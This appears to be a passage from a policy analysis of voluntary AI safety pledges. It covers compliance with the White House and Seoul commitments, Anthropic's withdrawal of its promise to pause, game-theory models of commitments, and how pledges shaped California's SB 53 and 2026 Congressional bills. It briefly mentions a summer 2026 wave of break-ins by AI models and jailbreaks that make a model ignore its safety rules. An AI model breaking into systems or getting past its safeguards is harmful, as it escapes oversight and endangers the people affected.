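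It is hard to say how much the pledge changed, because the score measures whether a company's published conduct matches its promise, and a company can match a promise without having changed anything because of it. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would surely have done anyway because it helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology.

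Journalists had reached similar conclusions earlier with different methods. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the commitment was worded so vaguely that a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied. Transformer also repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week, in which an employee said the process had failed. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but they relied on published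 evidence that excluded press reports, so the score did not take the employee's account into consideration.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

The second-highest scorer, Anthropic, later provided the clearest case of a company giving up a pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable.

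Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. It also provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and for Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers would examine. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

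Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from using it for more than two years. It wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Experts gave Fortune the same argument about competitors in July, saying that a company that pauses alone loses ground to less careful rivals.

Whether this was a broken promise is debatable. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so anyone who had read those terms had no reason to feel deceived. On the other hand, a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and pausing hurts most when a competitor is close behind. A company with a comfortable lead can wait for its safeguards whether or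 not it has promised to. The new policy lifts the restriction when a competitor is close behind.

The research institute GovAI took a position between Anthropic's critics and defenders. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI's researchers valued the roadmap and the risk reports, although both still depend largely on Anthropic's own reporting. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them. Transformer was blunter and headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*.

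GovAI's worry that other companies will follow matters more for the political debate. Campaigners have a single case to discuss when one developer weakens its policy and explains why, but if several do so, each can cite the others to justify its decision, and the original argument about competitors becomes true of all of them.

Anthropic's policy has continued to change, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. Anyone checking whether the company keeps its promises first has to find out which version was in force at the time, which is more work than most voters or legislators will do.

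### The Seoul commitments and the Accord

Anthropic's change also affects the pledge that it and fifteen other companies made in Seoul in 2024. Outsiders can easily check whether a signatory has published a safety policy with thresholds, but it is much harder for them to check whether the company would hold back a model that exceeded those thresholds.

A policy that allows Anthropic to carry on when a rival is close is hard to reconcile with the promise to hold such a model back. The company could reply that it chooses its thresholds and has not crossed any. It could also move a threshold before reaching it. Nobody is responsible under the Seoul text for deciding whether either response is good enough, so critics can call the new policy a breach and Anthropic can deny it without either having to concede. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its promises, including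 those from Seoul, next to the actions it has taken on each. The page makes clear how the company interprets its promises, which most signatories haven't done, but it can't show that the interpretation is right.

There has been little time for anyone to keep or break the Accord, as its first deadline is 31 December 2026. The signatories' earlier behaviour gives some indication of what to expect. Five of the six were among the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, and they averaged 71%, with Nvidia the lowest at 50%. The sixth, xAI, had not signed the 2023 commitments.

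Compliance with the Accord could also go undisclosed. The Accord allows a signatory to set up all four layers of control, do it well, and publish nothing. Under the scoring rule of Wang and colleagues, that signatory would get zero out of four, the same as one that had done nothing. The outside auditor is the easiest layer to check, because a company can name the firm it has hired. If a signatory hasn't named one some months after the deadline, outsiders could still reasonably become suspicious.

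### Why breaking a promise has to cost something

Anthropic's argument about competitors has a mathematical counterpart in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's model, two teams race to build a dominant AI system, and each chooses whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money and slow a team down, but skipping them risks a disaster in which that team loses everything it has gained.

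An example shows the problem. Suppose a team that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast and has a 50% chance of disaster. The prize is worth 100 over the time a careful team needs to win it, and two teams that finish together share it. The smaller costs and earnings along the way hardly matter in a short race with a large prize, so the example leaves them out. Each team's expected gain is then:

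| | The other team is careful | The other team skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| This team is careful | 50 | 0 |
| This team skips precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

The 75 comes from winning the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, with half the chance of keeping it. Each team does better by skipping precautions, whatever the other team does. But if both skip them, each gets 37.5 instead of the 50 it would get if both took them.

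This conflict arises only at intermediate risks of disaster, between 33% and 78% when the speed is 1.5. Above that range, careful teams prevail without any rule. Below it, skipping precautions is better for both teams, and a rule that punishes all risk-taking would do harm. Han and colleagues want to avoid such a rule because regulators seldom know in advance how risky a new technology is.

They propose letting each team choose before the race whether to offer to be careful, with an agreement holding only if both offer. A team that agrees and then skips precautions can be slowed down, either by the other team or by an institution such as the European Union, but a team that refuses can take risks without punishment. The researchers model a population of teams that copy the more successful strategies. They report that commitments backed by either kind of punishment lead to socially beneficial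 outcomes in all the short races they consider. In the range where the conflict exists, commitments also produce more safety than punishment alone.

The effect of punishing a cheat depends partly on how much it slows the punisher. In one of the paper's settings, a careful team that punishes a cheat slows itself from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5, so the cheat falls behind. In another, punishing slows both teams by 1, so the careful team stops while the cheat continues at 0.5.

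If breaking a pledge goes unpunished, the pledge can leave an honest company worse off than if nobody had promised anything. In the table, two teams without an agreement would both skip precautions and get 37.5 each. If both promise to be careful and only one keeps its word, the honest team gets 0 and the other gets 75. A company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a good reason not to sign, or to promise caution only as long as the others are cautious too. The second option resembles Anthropic's new policy. Han and colleagues distinguish "honest" unsafe behaviour, by teams that never committed themselves, from the dishonest kind, and announcing in advance that a pause depends on one's rivals is closer to the honest kind.

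In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless team's gains but harms nobody else, whereas most people who want AI safety laws are worried about harm to everyone else. If the model included that harm, caution would be socially preferable at risks far below 33%, and there would be less reason to fear regulating too much. The model also assumes that careful teams can tell when a partner has cheated, but Wang and colleagues often couldn't tell from public documents whether a company had kept its promises.

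AI pledges currently have no built-in punishment, since no institution can slow down a signatory and it is not obvious how Google could slow down OpenAI. The most likely substitute is the political debate. When a company breaks its pledge, customers may leave, journalists may write hostile articles, and legislators may return to a bill they had put aside. If audiences respond only to announcements, this substitute doesn't exist, and under this model the pledges will do little for safety.

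### Whether repeated declarations wear out

A long series of pledges might gradually lose its effect, even if no single breach attracts much attention. Floridi makes this argument about international declarations on AI in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. Twenty-eight governments signed one at Bletchley in November 2023. Others followed in Seoul, Paris and then New Delhi, where 88 countries and international organisations signed a non-binding text.

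Floridi compares declarations to money, which loses value when a central bank issues more of it and the economy produces no more goods. Similarly, if governments issue more declarations without enforcing more of them, each one has less influence on what people expect and do. The first may matter a good deal because it puts a subject on the agenda, and a second may reinforce it. By the tenth or twentieth, a new declaration can do harm by reminding everyone that the earlier ones led to nothing binding. People then stop listening, even though the danger has been real all along.

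In the worked example, an industry that wants to head off a law has to promise 20 units divided by the share that people believe. Suppose that people believe 80% of its first pledge, and that each disappointing pledge reduces their belief by a quarter:

| Pledge | Share that people believe | Units needed to end the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 25 |
| Second | 60% | 33 |
| Third | 45% | 44 |
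| Fourth | 34% | 59 |

The law would require only 50 units, so by the fourth pledge the industry would do better to accept it. If Floridi is right, unkept pledges can delay regulation only for a while. However, the rate of decline in the table is invented, and Floridi's argument is philosophical and does not measure whether people lose faith or how quickly.

Floridi distinguishes non-binding texts that lead towards a binding rule from those that replace one. For example, decades of non-binding texts preceded the European Union's data protection law and influenced its content. He lists four signs that a text may lead to a binding rule: an end date or a review, a stated path to such a rule with a timeline, specific duties for named actors, and some monitoring or reporting. He thinks a text with none of these almost certainly replaces a binding rule, and he places most of the prominent declarations,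 including those from Bletchley and Seoul, in this group.

The Accord partly meets this test. It gives six named companies specific tasks and requires some internal reporting at each. It mentions codification but sets no date for it, and it has no end date. The 2023 commitments also had some of these features. The companies promised public reports and intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, which works rather like an end date. Floridi considers his four signs necessary but not sufficient, so even a text with all four may still achieve nothing.

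He also warns that declarations give people a false sense of security, which reduces the political pressure for real regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because a declaration that nobody believes can't make anybody feel secure. Both claims could be true if they apply to different people. Specialists who have read every declaration since Bletchley may have stopped believing them, while people who see one signing on the news feel reassured. In that case, the people who know enough to object are too few to force a law, and the industry can keep issuing pledges for much longer than one would expect from the table.

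Floridi says that evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. This is a fair test, but applying it to company pledges would require separating their effect from that of events such as the break-ins of summer 2026, which themselves made a binding rule more likely.

### What a broken pledge does to the debate

The best support for the view that audiences respond to conduct comes from Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that has scored telecommunications and technology companies since 2015 on how well they respect their users' rights. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Kogen (2024), who read the project's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about its 2018 index. Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. Comparing companies'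 conduct can thus help campaigners, at least when somebody publishes scores year after year. The finding concerns digital rights campaigns, and it doesn't show that the public became keener on regulation.

People who follow AI closely do pay attention to what companies do. When Transformer reported on the first year of the White House commitments, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that voluntary testing would not be enough indefinitely and that outside assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary. But even after a year of patchy compliance, several people told Transformer that the commitments had been a good first step, because they were quick and flexible and let policymakers see a prototype of a possible rule.

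Wang and colleagues likewise recommended more precise wording, pledges that fit each company's role, and regular public reports, after finding that companies met only about half of the indicators on public evidence. None of these is a demand for a law. They note that a later White House pledge, on sexual images made without consent, already gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. Poor compliance may therefore lead to better pledges before it leads to legislation, which could disappoint campaigners who expect every breach to help their case for a law.

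Openness also exposes a company to more criticism. Anthropic published its old promise, announced the change and released the new text, so journalists and GovAI could compare the two. A developer that never promised to pause can behave the same way without attracting such coverage. If audiences punish only the breaches they can see, companies are safest if they promise little, use vague words and publish as little as possible about their conduct. Most of the 2023 commitments would already allow this, since a company can nearly always argue that it complied with words like "advancing privacy".

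Nobody has measured public support for AI regulation before and after a particular company broke a particular promise. The experiments on tuna and insecticides asked respondents to suppose that the companies would act, so they don't show what those people would have said after learning that the companies had not. Until someone tests this, it is reasonable to conjecture that a broken AI pledge reopens the dispute among campaigners and specialists, but little more than a guess that it does so among everyone else. The Accord is easier to study than most earlier pledges because companies committed to hiring an auditor by December, and a company that misses that deadline can't blame a difference of interpretation.

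## Whether AI pledges have delayed or prepared legislation

Legislative records are a good place to look for the political effects of pledges because they contain dated bills, votes and stated reasons. If pledges reduce demand for legislation, we would expect officials to cite them as a reason not to legislate, and bills to lose support after a signing. If pledges prepare the way for legislation, we would expect bills to copy measures that companies have already promised, and sponsors to use those promises as arguments. If pledges make both sides less willing to compromise, we would expect legislators who used to negotiate to stop, and some to reject weak bills because they are voluntary. In Egorov and Harstad's model, legislators may still want a law but wait to see whether companies act first.

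The record since 2023 contains some evidence for most of these predictions. The strongest is that California wrote several pledged measures into law.

### From the White House pledges to a veto in California

President Biden took the first binding step in October 2023, three months after seven companies signed pledges at the White House, by issuing an executive order on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some power over private industry, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training runs. They also had to share the results of their red-teaming, which the seven companies had already pledged to do.

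An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it. Biden's administration called on lawmakers to develop their own policies, and a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards. Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office in 2025, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Congress had not passed a law to replace it.

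California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with oversight from a new state board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that the companies' pledges made the bill unnecessary, or mention them at all. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences.

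Newsom pointed to work already under way, including guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which companies were free to ignore. This gives a little support to the view that pledges quiet demands for legislation. Non-binding government activity may have made waiting look more responsible, even if the companies' own promises did not. Newsom also warned that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security. Floridi makes the same complaint about non-binding declarations, and it resembles Edelman's criticism of laws.

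Wiener used the pledges to argue for legislation. In a statement that Courthouse News reported after the veto, he called the large labs' commitments admirable but said that such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### What California took from the pledges

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, especially while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

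California's SB 53 is the clearest case of codification, the writing of a pledge's content into binding law. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary commitments on safety testing and protocols, and says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". *What is California’s AI safety law?*, from the research institute Brookings, likewise describes the law as an attempt to convert years of corporate commitments into accountability that the state can enforce.

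Wiener's office wrote the press release while the governor was deciding whether to sign the bill, and calling a bill a codification makes it sound moderate. That makes the release weaker evidence of where the bill's text came from, since the working group was a more direct source. But the release is good evidence of how a sponsor can use pledges. Wiener could tell a governor who had vetoed his last bill that the new one mostly required companies to do what they had already promised.

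The resemblance is easy to see in the clauses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) goes through them one by one, shortly before the final vote:

| What companies had pledged | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
|---|---|
| To set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable (Seoul, 2024) | To publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it |
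| Not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risk below the threshold (Seoul, 2024) | To describe how they review risks when deciding whether to deploy a model |
| To have outsiders as well as staff attack their models (White House, 2023) | To describe how they use third parties to assess risks, and to report how far outsiders were involved |
| To protect model weights (White House, 2023) | To describe how they secure unreleased weights |

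In the pledges, companies promise to do things, while the law mostly requires them to describe what they do. It sets no standard for the thresholds or the testing. According to the committee, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider had tested its model. The law has no equivalent of the promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a company writes one into its own framework.

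SB 53 is also stronger than the pledges because a company must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty for a violation, whereas the Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception. The penalty is small, though. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

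SB 53 makes it harder for a company to break its framework secretly, but lets the company change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause would be lawful under this clause.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. The committee lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while several business associations opposed it or demanded amendments. This fits the earlier prediction that company support produces laws that companies find easy to accept. It doesn't prove that the pledges weakened the bill, because the industry would have lobbied against audits without the pledges too.

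### Audits were in bills before they were in the Accord

Unlike safety frameworks, outside audits did not become compulsory in California. Legislators proposed requiring them but dropped the requirement in 2025. Two other auditing bills also did not become law that year. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors.

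Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require frontier model developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Sam Liccardo, another Democrat, said in mid-September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing.

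Two weeks later, six companies promised to work with outside auditors. The idea had been in a bill two months before the Accord existed, so the companies were promising a version of what legislators were already proposing. People may still say that Congress codified the Accord if it eventually requires audits. Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts such a promise from an industry that wants to forestall a law, but companies would also make one if they simply expected the requirement and wanted to be ready.

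Government review of unreleased models is a more promising example of a voluntary measure that preceded proposed legislation. In June 2026, Trump issued a voluntary order requesting up to 30 days' access before release, and by late September a Senate bill would have required at least 45. The similarity suggests that the order may have influenced the bill, but nobody involved has publicly said they copied it.

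### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's SB 53. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The limit on releases was closer to the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models than anything in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that made it much more like SB 53.

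Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal agencies to set minimum safety standards, which could draw on best practices "emerging from industry commitments". Campaigners for a stricter law can therefore use pledges as the minimum it should require, whereas a company might hope that legislators will require nothing more.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* calls it relatively strong and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported using it. Their support fits the idea that companies with safety policies don't mind a law that makes rivals adopt them. It is much harder to tell whether the pledges led the companies to that position, because companies with the most developed safety work are also the most likely to sign pledges.

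The pledges can't have started the European Union's move toward binding duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023, a month before the White House pledges. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. They got less than they wanted, since the final act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

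The European dispute shows that governments sometimes propose self-regulation as a substitute for law, and that a legislature can refuse even when pledges are in place. Wiener's office notes that under the European act, companies give their safety plans to a government agency in private, while California's SB 53 requires public but less detailed disclosure.

### The attempts to override state laws

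AI companies have their own reason to want a federal law, since it could override, or "preempt", the state laws they would otherwise have to follow one by one. Republican leaders in Congress first tried to preempt state laws without creating a federal safety standard. They proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, then shortened this to five years and applied it only to states that wanted federal broadband grants. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 in July 2025, as Lima-Strong (2025) recounts in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*.

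Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but failed again in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that overriding state laws without a meaningful federal substitute was "dead in the water".

The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium. Many opponents were worried about child safety and copyright, which the frontier safety pledges mostly leave aside. A senator could have fully trusted the companies' red-teaming and still voted against the moratorium, so the vote does not prove that the Senate considered the companies' promises an inadequate substitute for law.

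Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to deal with them. In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework recommending national uniformity and no new AI regulator. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* points out that the framework imposes no obligations and overrides no state law.

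About a day after Trump signed the June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews, AI companies were lobbying Congress harder than before, according to Semafor. They hoped the order would strengthen their case for federal legislation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited leaders of both parties with recommendations that included mandatory model reviews. OpenAI also urged Congress to build on state laws, an approach Semafor described as a departure from earlier Republican attempts to override them.

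The companies remained interested in a law despite the voluntary scheme. They may have cared more about escaping the state-by-state rules than about mandatory review, but they were willing to offer the review in exchange.

Trump's order seems to have made some Democrats less cooperative. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Semafor that before the order "we were willing to talk", which is a small piece of evidence for the hardening view. But Semafor also reported that many Democrats wanted to wait until after the November elections, when they might claim more of the credit for a law. They would have had that reason to wait even without the order.

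### Congress in the weeks before the Accord

By September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI models, leaders of AI companies were asking for oversight more urgently. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) names Altman, Amodei and Musk among them. Trump led the opposition and dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, according to sources, a bill that Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were preparing was the only one with a chance before 2027. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut".

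On the same day, Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill that would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. He asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, and Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul said Congress should understand the technology better first and that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

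Early on 29 September, hours before the White House lunch, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two sides had no agreement, so the committee could take up the bill only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

The negotiations had stopped before anyone signed the Accord. This timing matters because someone looking back could easily blame the Accord for the failure, since the companies signed it on Tuesday and Congress went home that week without passing a law.

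### The bill that the Senate blocked on the day of signing

On 29 September, the Senate blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked to pass it by unanimous consent. The board would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

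Cruz objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He mentioned the race with China and said Congress shouldn't legislate hastily. In Roll Call's account, he didn't argue that the companies had already solved the problem. The White House released the text of the Accord later that day, although senators knew the meeting was taking place.

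Because one objection was enough, the episode does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. The bill probably had a poor chance of passing in that form, with or without the Accord.

The officials who stopped or declined to support legislation gave a variety of reasons:

| Official | Decision | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom (2024) | Vetoed SB 1047 | It targeted models by size and cost, and ignored how people used them |
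| Paul (16 September 2026) | Blocked the kill-switch bill | Congress should understand the technology first; the requirement was too open-ended |
| Cruz (29 September 2026) | Blocked the safety-board bill | Too much power for the board; state laws; China |
| Johnson (29 September 2026) | Promised no legislation | Danger of losing the race to China; praised the companies' statement of principles |

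House Speaker Mike Johnson's response comes closest to fitting the quieting view. Roll Call reports that after the lunch he promised only to "continue to assess and further deliberate", and praised the industry's statement of principles instead of describing a law he would like. But he had warned a day earlier that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress regulated too heavily, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. The Accord gave him an argument for a position he had reached without it.

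When a reporter asked why people should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation, as Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports.

Public statements could understate or exaggerate the influence of pledges, because stated reasons don't always match motives. A senator who privately found the pledges reassuring might avoid saying so because trusting AI companies is unpopular. Another who had always opposed regulation might cite a pledge only because it sounds better than simple opposition.

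### How legislators responded to the Accord

Legislators who wanted a law generally didn't treat the Accord as a substitute for one. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies approaching huge initial public offerings would put safety ahead of their share price. Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an article the same day calling for mandatory testing before release. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing his bill (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

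Republican senator Thom Tillis took a middle position. He described the White House meeting as a way to start the process, in which the industry would work out what "self-imposed regs" it could accept, perhaps with some kind of certification. His position is close to the view that pledges prepare the way for legislation. Basu reported that Amodei also called the Accord a start, while Sacks treated it as finished.

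The day after the signing, Senate Democrats blocked a bill meant to protect households from the energy costs of data centres. The bill required state regulators only to consider making companies pay. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* quotes the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer: "They want it optional, which means zero." The House had passed the same bill by 417 votes to 3 earlier that month, with support from nearly all Democrats, so the Senate vote may be a sign that the party's position was hardening on this related issue.

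Senate Democrats may have lost patience with voluntary measures, but they also had an election five weeks away and a reason to deny Republicans a success. The bill wasn't about AI safety, and Schumer didn't blame the Accord for his vote, so the episode is weak evidence that pledges make compromise harder.

The Federal Trade Commission needs no new law to investigate alleged harms from AI, and the Accord gives signatories no immunity from its investigations. But an investigation doesn't show that pledges led to stronger rules, because the commission could investigate deceptive claims or other harms even if nobody had signed a pledge.

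### After the midterm elections

The industry did not expect the Accord to protect it for long. Gold (2026) reported on 2 October, in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if they all agreed. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two thirds of both chambers, including at least eleven Republican senators.

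These numbers make preemption less likely and a new safety law only somewhat more likely. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democrats will probably treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act with a similar approach. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, so the bill might lose the bipartisan sponsorship it began with.

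Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, mandatory incident reports and independent audits before release. Unlike the Accord's audits, hers could stop a dangerous release.

The two parties have also shown signs of cooperation. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In an AP report that WFTV republished, Cruz said he hoped Republicans and Democrats could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that members of both parties support bills to require risk frameworks from frontier developers, which would apply the central idea of SB 53 nationwide.

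Congress can investigate companies without the president's signature, and it may draw on their pledges when it does. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) warns that companies which make public safety commitments could face congressional inquiries. A committee could ask a signatory of the Accord for its auditor's reports, which the Accord allows signatories to keep private. It could also question the company under oath about its pledge, even though no court can enforce it.

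On 3 December the White House announced target dates for carrying out the Accord. The same day, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, one of the Accord's signatories. Elizabeth Warren said that his actions showed why Congress had an obligation to pass laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The hearing concerned a scandal involving chip exports to China, which has little to do with AI audits. A signatory's conduct elsewhere can evidently weaken the case for self-regulation even if the signatory keeps its pledge.

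As of early December, Congress had still not agreed on the text of an AI safety law, and AP reported that lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should override state rules. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier. She attributed this to greater public engagement and pressure from new state laws, and did not credit the Accord.

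### Why the order of events does not show cause

More than three years after the first White House pledges, the United States has no federal AI safety statute. A critic might conclude that the pledges worked as a delaying tactic, while a supporter might point out that California's SB 53 followed them. Supporting either argument requires an estimate of what would have happened without the pledges.

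Federal policy could easily have been the same without the Accord. Trump rescinded Biden's order, tried to restrain state laws and opposed new limits on AI long before the Accord. Congress has also been slow to regulate technology where no comparable pledge existed. For example, a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled, according to AP's September report.

A pledge can also reduce a law's chances without visibly changing the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a federal safety law had a 5% chance of passing in the last three months of 2026, and that the Accord reduced this to 2%. The Accord would have cut the law's chances by more than half, but Congress would almost certainly have passed nothing either way, so an observer who saw only the outcome couldn't detect the effect.

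The break-ins of summer 2026 increased demands for regulation and also led to the Accord. If calls for a law grew after the signing, the incidents could be the cause, and that growth would hide any decrease caused by the Accord. The elections then changed control of Congress before the companies' first deadline. To isolate the Accord's effect, a researcher would need to compare this Congress with one that faced the same incidents and election without the Accord.

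Comparing countries doesn't show whether pledges delayed or prepared legislation, because no comparable country went without them. The companies that signed pledges in Seoul came from North America, Europe and Asia, and the largest sell their models around the world. The European Union passed a binding law while these companies were making promises, and the United States did not. Since the same pledges covered both markets, they can't explain the difference by themselves. The timing of legislation, the parties in power and attitudes to regulation are more likely explanations.

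California offers a slightly better comparison, since Wiener proposed a strict bill and a more modest one, SB 53, to the same governor a year apart. Newsom vetoed the first and signed SB 53, which Wiener presented as a codification of companies' pledges. But SB 53 also followed the advice of Newsom's own expert group and dropped much of what companies disliked, so he might have signed it even without the pledges.

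### What the record rules out

The record rules out some of the stronger claims about pledges. California enacted a binding law after two rounds of them, and the law's sponsor used the pledges to argue for it, so pledges don't make binding law impossible. They also don't reliably lead to a national law within a few years. The Accord can't have caused the Senate talks to stall, because the negotiators had already announced the standstill that morning. Warner, Hawley and others in Congress continued to ask for mandatory rules after the Accord.

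Voluntary measures do not appear so far to have split the parties neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation, since Republicans wrote the kill-switch bill and co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Such measures may still make particular negotiations harder, which is consistent with Cantwell's complaint about the June order and the Democrats' rejection of the optional data-centre bill.

The record doesn't rule out a delay of a few months, or a law that ends up weaker because companies had already defined what reasonable safety looks like. SB 53 is compatible with the second possibility. A delay may soon be easier to detect, because the Accord's target date for minimum standards, 31 January 2027, falls in the first weeks of the new Congress. If legislators who support mandatory audits postpone a vote until they see whether the companies meet that date, they will be waiting as Egorov and Harstad's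 regulator does, and they may give that reason publicly.

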